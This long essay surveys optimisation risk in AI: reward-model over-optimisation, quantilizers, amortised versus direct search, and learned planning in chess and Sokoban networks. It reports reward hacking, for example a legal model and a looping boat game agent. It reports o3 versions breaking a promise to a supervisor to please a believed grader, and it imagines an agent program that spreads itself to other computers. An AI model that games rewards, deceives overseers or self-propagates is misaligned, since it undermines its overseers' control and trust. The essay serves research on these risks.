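If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applied. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to find text that the larger model overrated. The best text it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they expect that future reward sources could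 have heavier tails. A cap on the score rules out their extreme case but not the fooling plans in the table, which need only the maximum score.

The effect of a scorer's errors also depends on which responses it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested the effect of reversing a scorer's verdicts on either the best or the worst responses as optimisation increased. When the verdicts on the best responses were wrong, results could look acceptable at low KL divergence and then collapse. Strong selection mostly compares candidates near the top, so a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how hard a system can safely optimise against it.

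The same problem turns up in models trained to reason before they answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO for 476 steps. The proxy reward climbed while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 0.43, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and much more legal jargon. The measurements showed no early improvement in accuracy either. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, although the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training logs often give this figure as an average per token, and if this one is, the divergence over whole answers would be much larger. Even so, the small reported divergence did not mean the model was safe from over-optimisation. The proxy seems to have been almost unrelated to whether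 answers were correct, which makes it more like the scorer that overrates common outputs than the one with a few rare blind spots.

Better judges help only up to a point. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. It also reports that letting the judge reason for longer doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit.

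### Limiting how hard a system chooses

One remedy is to stop increasing n in best-of-n sampling when true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under the conditions it studies, true reward has at most one peak as n grows, and it offers a procedure for finding that peak. The procedure must be calibrated once on a sample of true rewards, so it suits tasks where people can check some answers properly and is of little use for plans whose real value nobody can judge beforehand.

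Best-of-n also limits how much selection can favor any one answer. An answer can win only if it appears among the n, so its chance of winning is at most n times its chance of appearing on a single attempt, however highly the scorer rates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and single-attempt sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 bits for n = 100.

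Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, turned this kind of limit into a design called a quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in the baseline.

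The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same score would start from the trades that ordinary traders make. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in that baseline, so the expected harm can't rise more than 1/q-fold. If ordinary trading causes a crash on one day in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one on at most one day in 10 million. This limit holds even if nobody included crashes in the score or thought of them. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very probably fine, but choosing as hard as possible might find only bad ones.

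The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no other method gets a higher average score for the same cap on how much more likely any action can become. With the normal errors from the start of this section, a quantilizer with q = 1% reaches a true value of 1.88, against 1.77 for best-of-100, which has the same 100-fold cap. With q = 10% it reaches 1.24, against 1.09 for best-of-10. But if the scorer makes only ordinary errors, the best of a million plans is worth 3.4, so the 10% quantilizer gives up nearly two-thirds of the available value.

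In return, a quantilizer is much less likely to pick a plan that fools the scorer. If such plans make up one in 10,000 of the baseline, the 10% quantilizer picks one at most 0.1% of the time and the 1% quantilizer at most 1% of the time. At q = 0.01%, the top slice could consist entirely of fooling plans, so the upper limit on the chance of picking one is 100%. The guarantee gives no protection whenever bad actions are at least as common in the baseline as q.

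A quantilizer can fail in other ways. Its guarantee covers only harms, so if the baseline's large harms are offset by large hidden benefits, the selection may keep the harms and lose the benefits. The guarantee also applies to each selection as a whole, so a system that quantilizes each of 20 steps separately at q = 10% can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the baseline, even though every step is fairly ordinary. A quantilizer also needs a trusted baseline, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. Turner doubts that any top slice of all possible plans would consist mostly of plans that really make diamonds. Recorded human behaviour is the obvious source, but it contains only what people already do.

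This makes a quantilizer a poor fit for tasks that people have failed at for decades. In the earlier example, a decent cancer cure turns up once in a billion attempts and a ruthless one once in a trillion. To have a good chance of finding a cure, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and the ruthless plan then has a chance of at most one in 1,000. If the rates were reversed, the same q would offer no protection, and a larger q would make a cure unlikely.

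## Why no system can search every outcome, and how trained networks act without trying

A quantilizer deliberately gives up some value to search less hard. Every real system has to give up far more, because the number of possible plans grows much faster than any computer can check them. A scorer's rare blind spots do harm only when a search is large enough to find them. The risk of harm therefore depends heavily on how many plans a system can compare, and on what it does when it can't compare enough.

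### How fast plans multiply

Suppose a machine has ten options at each of 100 steps, which gives it 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. At 10²⁰ plans a second, checking them all would take 10⁸⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁷² years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Faster hardware barely helps, because a tenfold gain in speed adds only one step to the length of the plans that the machine can check exhaustively. In one second it can check every plan of 20 steps. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have checked every plan of 37 steps but not every plan of 38.

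A search can be much shorter when the problem has structure. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten blocks of ten, and the choices in one block don't affect which choices are best in another. The machine can then solve each block separately and still find the best of all 10¹⁰⁰ plans. This takes 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ checks, or a billionth of a second. So brute force is impossible, but a machine that can tell how a problem breaks up may still find excellent plans.

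The Outcome Pump avoids this limit because it calculates nothing, and its user waits through only one run no matter how many it discards. A computer uses time and energy to evaluate every candidate.

### Search with limited resources

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, built their theory of intelligence around this difficulty. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A symbol structure is an arrangement of symbols, such as an equation or a description of a chess position. On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates.

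Their example is the equation 7X + 3 = 2X + 18. The test is whether a number makes the two sides equal, and a crude generator would try one number after another. A better generator makes only changes that keep the solution the same and bring the equation closer to the form "X = something". It subtracts 2X from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 5, and gets X = 3 with no wrong steps. This generator avoids most wrong answers because part of the test is built into it.

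Newell and Simon held that intelligence lies in keeping the search small, and that the amount of searching doesn't measure it. Chess programs of their day sometimes searched trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Masters could do this because they recognised about 50,000 patterns on the board, each of which suggested suitable moves. The lecture also describes the problem of using 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A patient person could try every arrangement, but a cleverer one would notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

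They thought fast, broad search was an unpromising way to play good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching very fast. Even so, it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

The early risk thought experiments assumed a system that generates possible solutions and tests them, like the ones Newell and Simon described, but without limits on its resources. Newell and Simon had excluded systems that could search an exponentially growing tree without running out of resources, because no real computer or person can do that. The thought experiments also replaced the test with a score. A program solving an equation can stop when it finds a value that passes the test, but a machine that must find the highest score has to rule out every alternative first.

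However, limiting the search doesn't prevent the deaths in the cancer story. The missile plan is short, and Alexander thought of it without a supercomputer, so even a small search could include it.

The limitless searcher also has a formal version. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible description of the world, and gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). A description ten bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximizes

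Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward that π would earn if q were the world)

where the sum runs over all those programs. No computer can carry this out, since no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce its next output. A version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time is computable in principle, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, and 300 bits is less than forty characters of text.

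### Working out an answer or having learned it

Most AI systems don't try to approximate AIXI. Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, drew the relevant distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimisation means working out the best answer to a new case by searching at the moment of decision. In a situation s, the system predicts a score R(s, a) for each available action a and takes

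a = argmax R(s, a)

where argmax means the action that gives the highest value. The standard example is a program that builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position and picks the move that leads to the best results.

Amortised optimisation means learning beforehand a mapping from situations to good answers, then applying it without a new search. The developers collect many situations s₁, s₂, … with successful actions a₁, a₂, … and train a function f to make the total error as small as possible:

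choose f to minimise Σ error(f(sᵢ), aᵢ), then act by a = f(s)

(Millidge's own formulas come from statistics and describe estimating the parameters of a probability distribution. One of the commenters on the post found them confusing and suggested simpler forms like these.)

The navigation program on the way to the airport optimises directly by comparing three routes. A taxi driver who turns onto the ring road at five o'clock without thinking is using an amortised solution, learned over years of driving. The term comes from spreading a cost over many uses. If training takes a billion units of computing, one search takes 10,000 and one use of the trained function takes 1, training uses less computing overall than repeated searching after about 100,000 decisions.

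Millidge thinks that almost all of modern machine learning, including language models, is amortised. He believes Yudkowsky was picturing "a direct optimizer of unbounded power", and people can control only the reward function of such a machine. With more computing power, a direct optimiser can move arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power to play arbitrarily well, while a network that learns from examples has to see millions of games.

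He concludes that an amortised system's behaviour should stay close to its training data, so developers can influence it through their choice of data as well as the reward. If dangerous acts are very unlikely in the data, better training should make the system safer by matching the data more closely, and the main risk is that it generalises wrongly. He also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability.

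Suppose somebody trained a network on records of ten thousand rescues by fire crews, each pairing a situation with the action taken. Faced with the burning building, the network would probably send a person through the door or put a ladder to the window. The explosion would score well on distance from the building, but the network doesn't compute that score or compare futures, so a high score can't lead it to choose the explosion.

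This safety comes with a limitation. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such textbook, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a model that imitates the data better will produce better imitations of those guesses. A quantilizer that starts from recorded human behaviour has the same limitation.

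### A chess network with no search

Chess is a good test of how well a learned mapping handles new cases, because new games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second on each move, so the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on a single Stockfish process. The researchers then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates.

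The program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not work through the opponent's replies. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that the ratings may differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups of players may be rated on different scales, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

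They also ran a tournament between programs and gave each one 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data. The table gives some of the results. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that follows the same approach. Without search, these two programs pick the move that leads to the position their network rates best.

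| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a move | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The networks are strong by themselves, but search still makes a large difference. AlphaZero's network without search is rated 478 points below the same program with search, so by the usual Elo formula it would score about 6% of the available points against it. Ruoss and colleagues did not close the gap to Stockfish, and they were unsure whether larger networks would.

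Their program is only partly amortised, because it still searches one move ahead, using learned scores to pick the best of 30 moves. They also trained smaller networks to go straight from a position to a move. Those solved 66% of a set of puzzles, while networks of the same size that scored each move solved 83%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the direct networks having far fewer training examples.

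One weakness shows how a system can play well without pursuing a win. When the network is far ahead, several moves may all fall into its highest category. It then picks among them almost at random, with no memory of what it was doing a move earlier. It may start on one way to force checkmate, switch to another and eventually draw or lose. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish, which does search, choose the move when all of the top five seemed more than 99% likely to win, so the bot occasionally had help from search.

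Networks have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that reaches grandmaster level without search. It chose each move in a single pass and won all five games against a person rated above 2100. But Leela's networks learn from games in which the program searches before each move. In both projects the search happened earlier, and the network stores some of the results.

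Ruoss and colleagues regard their method as fairly safe because it needs a strong teacher to begin with, and the student is unlikely to go far beyond the teacher. They contrast it with self-play and reinforcement learning, where no such teacher sets a limit.

### When learned habits go wrong

Millidge's reassurance depends on what is in the training data and on how the network generalizes from it to new cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the same reward until somebody moved the coin. It had learned a habit that happened to match the goal during training, without searching or forming a bad plan.

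A record of fire crews' rescues is fixed before training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, and training reinforces those that earn reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a boat that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. Once training had found and reinforced the loop, the boat could repeat it without comparing it with alternatives. A commenter on Millidge's post argued that developers with more computing power would mostly use it to generate more experience. Over enough training, the solutions that a direct optimiser would find end up in the data, and removing the bad ones might be as hard as keeping them out of a direct search.

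A different commenter pointed out that people can use a single reward model directly, through best-of-n sampling, or in an amortised way, by training the language model on the rewards beforehand. Gao and colleagues found that the true score rose and then fell with both methods, so moving the search from the moment of decision into training doesn't make a flawed score safe. It does let developers look for a trained habit before anyone relies on it, whereas the result of a direct search doesn't exist until the case comes up.

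Critics also thought that Millidge had attributed a feature of current networks to a whole method. They argued that almost any behaviour, including a dangerous planner's, could be described as fitting some distribution, so modelling a distribution doesn't make a system harmless. Another critic asked why anyone should be able to predict behaviour far outside the training data when nobody can list all the situations that might arise there. I think the critics are right that calling a system "amortised" doesn't guarantee that it is safe, but the term still helps people decide what to examine, namely the data and unfamiliar cases.

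### Reward as a training signal or a goal

The machines in the stories pursue a score. Turner argued in 2022 that we should not think of reward in reinforcement learning this way, at least for methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without planning. The reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the training algorithm uses it to make whatever led to the action more likely next time. This process doesn't require the agent to want reward or know that reward exists.

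His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The button strengthens the habits the robot has just used, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could seize it, but that would only train it to seize buttons, and nothing in its history gives it a reason to want that. Similarly, people know that some drugs would be intensely rewarding, but most don't set out to become addicts.

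Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, Turner argues, but did not produce animals that care about passing on genes. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches the bin, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the bin, and the robot may end up valuing either. AIXI does seek reward because it is defined to maximize reward, but Turner knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI as the method improves.

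Others disagree about how far this extends. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Millidge agreed with Turner about methods without planning but objected that programs like AlphaGo, which combine a network with search, maximize reward directly.

Turner changed part of his argument in 2025. He had reasoned that a young agent would know nothing about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have such thoughts for training to strengthen. He therefore considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system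 that reliably prefers reward to completing its task and tampers with the reward signal to get it.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, have since tested whether models act on their beliefs about reward. This is hard to measure because a model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

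The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as a liking for double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between authorities that were not graders changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, against 33 for the unmodified model.

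These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only reinforces habits. The documents gave the model no rewards, only a belief about what a grader would reward, and its behaviour followed that belief. When the late version believed the grader valued honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone, even though, according to the documents, the company's leadership wanted the task finished. That comes close to preferring reward to the task, but it falls short of Turner's prediction because the test did not involve tampering with the reward signal.

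The experiment also doesn't show that the model was searching for reward. Training could have built a habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing it, which the network can apply like any other habit. The study's definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The tested versions had no safety training, so the rates may not hold for models that companies release. Still, Turner's original argument is now a weak basis for ruling out reward as a goal, because a model that understands reward as a training signal can come to aim at it.

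### Systems that do some of each

Strong systems usually combine both methods. Stockfish 17, the strongest chess engine when *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) appeared, searches through moves and uses a neural network to help judge the positions it reaches. AlphaGo's network suggests promising moves, so the search can skip most of the others. The imagined AI that might have filled the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would also have combined the two.

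Millidge expects the first highly general AI systems to be hybrids that mostly use learned responses, because these take much less computation, though he says he is highly uncertain. He thinks people work this way too. Psychologists find that people rely on habit when a task is familiar or they are tired or distracted, and plan ahead when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

Even when people do plan, they rarely rank whole plans. Wentworth describes someone who needs to go to the supermarket. There are a dozen shops around, so choosing one can wait. The shopper's calendar is full, so they choose a time first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests the end of the day, and after that the nearest shop will do. Suppose there are 12 shops, 40 possible times and 5 routes. Ranking whole plans would mean comparing 12 × 40 × 5 = 2,400 of them, while choosing the time, then the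 shop, then the route means comparing at most 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 options. The shopper might miss the best plan but will still get the groceries home.

People disagree about how much this kind of planning contributes. A sceptic told Wentworth that a network might consider ten plans, or a million, but that its success depends mostly on which plans it thinks of. Statistics partly support the sceptic. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution and the judge is perfect, the best of 100 plans is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9. Training that raised the average plan by five standard deviations would therefore help more than a search through a million. Wentworth replied that people can take on almost any task, such as when a colleague had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He argued that nobody has a ready-made habit for that,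 so people must have some general ability to search for solutions, though he agreed that most rarely use it.

Long plans also fail because prediction errors accumulate. If a planner predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of 100 steps right about 0.6% of the time. In the discussion under his post, Millidge says that people who build planning systems therefore have them plan again after every step. Such a system only has to choose a decent next action and observe the result, so it never needs to find the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans.

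It is harder to tell whether a network that appears to run on habit contains a search. In 2022, Millidge thought a powerful search was unlikely, since a standard network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no way to branch. Commenters answered that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. They also noted that a language model has a kind of loop, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Millidge had already raised that possibility and pointed out that a scratchpad is meant to let a model carry information from one step to the next. His assessment predates reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Researchers have also since found signs of look-ahead inside some trained networks.

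## How search returns inside networks, in reasoning and in agent loops

A developer can train a network to answer directly, with no search at the moment of decision, and still end up with a system that searches. Training may build a small search into the network. A language model may write out several attempts at a problem and keep the one that works. Software may also call the model in an agent loop, repeatedly running what it proposes and returning the results. Detecting a search inside a network takes painstaking experiments, while anyone with access to an agent loop's log can read what it tried.

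### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser (in plainer terms, a learned optimiser).

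The definition depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, strong play doesn't show that a chess network runs a search, since the network may only be reproducing the results of a search that its teacher ran.

A learned optimiser could be searching for the wrong thing. Developers choose the score that guides training but not the one the network uses in its own search, and the two need to agree only on cases seen in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, in training mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or for anything red. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, an agent that looks for red things will skilfully find its way to the red object. The game-playing agent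 that ran to the right instead of to the coin made a similar mistake, but a habit of running right fails as soon as a level requires something else, while a planner with the wrong goal can still pursue it skilfully.

The argument assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent goal. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

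### A chess network that looks ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one of the networks behind Leela Chess Zero. The network has 109 million parameters, chooses each move in a single pass with no outside search, and plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, the researchers kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4.

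The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the changed run into the original run. If the network picked the knight move without looking ahead, the numbers for h4 should hardly matter. But copying the numbers for the square where White's second move would land cut the odds of the right first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Copying the numbers for even the most sensitive unrelated square cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

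They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. To switch it off, they set one number to zero out of about 1.5 million of the same type. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple classifier to predict where White's next move would land from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

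The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues don't call this a search, because they followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran that test on 609 puzzles in which the same network gave each of two good lines about an even chance. Disturbing the square where a later move in one line would land often made the network favour the other line, as expected if it were comparing the two. In longer puzzles, Cruz found traces of the player's third move and, very faintly, the fourth. Cruz could not rule out that all of this was sophisticated pattern matching.

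The network doesn't always play the winning line, even when it has worked it out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the last. This is not rare, since the same selection rules yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the lost solutions led to checkmate. The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as usual.

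The network also has an output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, it estimated better chances for the player after the right move than after the move the network chose. The late layers seem to favor safe, quiet moves, and 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers to counter that tendency, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

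So the network has candidates, predictions and something like a score, but habit also influences its choice. A cautious habit could similarly hold back a dangerous plan. A network can also compute more than its behaviour shows, so anyone who judges a system only by its answers may underestimate it.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers know more about the mechanics of planning in networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent on levels with four boxes without giving it a built-in model of how the game works. The agent's network runs through its three main layers three times before each move.

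A simple classifier read from the network's internal numbers whether the agent would push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these answers traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent seemed to replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

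To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. They then altered the agent's internal numbers so that the plan contained the long route. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size made the agent take the long route in no more than 34% of levels on average.

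Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. Some of its internal maps of the board each stand for one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way. Learned connections extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route that leads nowhere and erase it, so another route can take its place. If two routes remain for one box, they suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one is left. Erasing the values that the 59 route-carrying maps kept from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps.

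This is a search, though a very small one. The researchers' worked example has two candidate routes for one box. There are 24 ways to match four boxes to four targets, each with many possible routes and orders of play, but the mechanism they describe never ranks whole plans. It settles each box's route square by square. The only outcomes it can predict are positions on the grid, and it has no information about anything outside the puzzle.

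Taufeeque and colleagues write that no learned optimisers of this kind were known in 2019 and that their network is one. The claim is weakest on the score. Training took 0.1 off the reward for every step, so a faithful copy of that score would rank short routes above long ones, but the values on the maps don't contain the length of a route. Short routes are usually chosen because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Committing to the first route that connects is closer to stopping at an acceptable answer than to maximizing.

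People also disagree about how general a procedure has to be to count as search. A network that can only play Sokoban searches in the loose sense of trying possibilities and evaluating them, but some people reserve the word for methods that can take on any problem from a broad class. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about learned optimisers whose goals and methods carry over to the real world, and a Sokoban network's do not.

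The equivalent evidence for language models is harder to interpret. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work that could partly predict a model's future words from its internal state but did not focus on whether the model uses this information. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the most extensive analysis of a language model they cite, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives explanations that hold only for the prompts examined. Results from chess and Sokoban cannot show how far ahead a language model plans when it answers an open-ended question.

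### Attempts on paper

Some of a reasoning model's search is visible in its written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises a plan to how DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stops partway through its reasoning and corrects itself.

Suppose someone asks such a model to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once. It might start with 3 × 8 = 24, then reject this because the leftover 3 and 8 can't cancel out. After several failures it might try 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), calculate that this equals 24, and stop. The candidates are the expressions it tries, the arithmetic predicts the value of each, and the test is whether that value is 24. The model takes the first expression that passes, as Newell and Simon's equation solver would.

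Many questions have no such test, so the model has to judge its own answers. If its attempts were independent, this would be the Outcome Pump's procedure, with the model's approval in place of the absence of a reset. If 20% of attempts are right, and the model accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is right 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71% of the time. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, the same checker brings this down to 9%. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise these figures, because the model stops at the first answer it approves. They would rise only with better attempts or better checks.

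Real attempts aren't independent, which is the main advantage of writing them down. A model that has seen why one approach fails can use that reason to choose the next. The baseline distribution therefore shifts during the search, which never happens with the Pump.

Developers can also add a search from outside the model with best-of-n sampling, which gives each sampled answer a numerical score and picks the highest-scoring one. A single chain of reasoning usually lacks both the score and the strict rule of choice. Best-of-n sampling doesn't predict what would happen if somebody acted on the answer, unless the scorer does so.

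The two methods would treat the burning building differently. A reasoning model asked how to rescue someone might list a ladder, a wet blanket and the fire service, and think through what could go wrong with each. If it considered an explosion, it would probably reject the idea, because it judges plans using much of what people have written about rescues. A scorer that measured only the person's distance from the building would pick the explosion if it appeared among the samples. Training that rewarded distance alone could also weaken the reasoning model's tendency to reject such plans.

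### A request for more paperclips

The early stories begin with a searcher already in place, but *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a forum essay, describes one that appears in answer to a question. The essay imagines a language model that has no goals, has no memory between calls and cannot follow a thought for longer than a person could in about ten seconds. A user who needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow asks for the best way to get them, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

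The user reads the program and doesn't run it. The author then considers what might have happened if the user had. The program might have crashed or placed a lot of orders. But one call to the model might also have identified poor coordination between the pieces and proposed a fix. Later calls could then rewrite the program, spread it to other computers with a command found in the user's typing history, keep a database of results and shut down the less organised copies. The result would be a program that searches ruthlessly for paperclips, even though the model that made it never had that goal.

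The author sees agents as just the most convenient way for very good answers to do damage. The author finds the same basic intuition in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* but doesn't assume that the model itself searches. Search happens during training, where the author thinks it can't hurt anyone, and again in whatever the model's answer sets in motion.

A model could now easily propose a program that calls a model, because agent loops are ordinary products and recent text is full of them. Usually it doesn't have to, because developers supply the loop and train models to work inside it, as they did with GLM-5. This makes present agents a weaker match for the essay's model, which had never had a reason to learn to pursue a task across many calls. Since present agents have had that training, they can't show whether a model without it would be dangerous.

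The essay's program, as written, also searches poorly. It generates ideas and executes all of them, but it never scores them by counting paperclips, never compares them to choose the best, and never passes the results of one call to another. The author admits that the model name in the code is made up. The code also misspells one of its variables, so it would ask the model to implement a blank suggestion.

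An agent loop makes up for much of this by feeding results back to the model, which greatly improves the odds of finishing a long task. If each step works 95% of the time and nothing checks for failures, a chain of 100 steps will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. A program that detects every failure and can try each step up to three times completes the chain about 98.8% of the time. Real agents do worse because they miss some of their failures.

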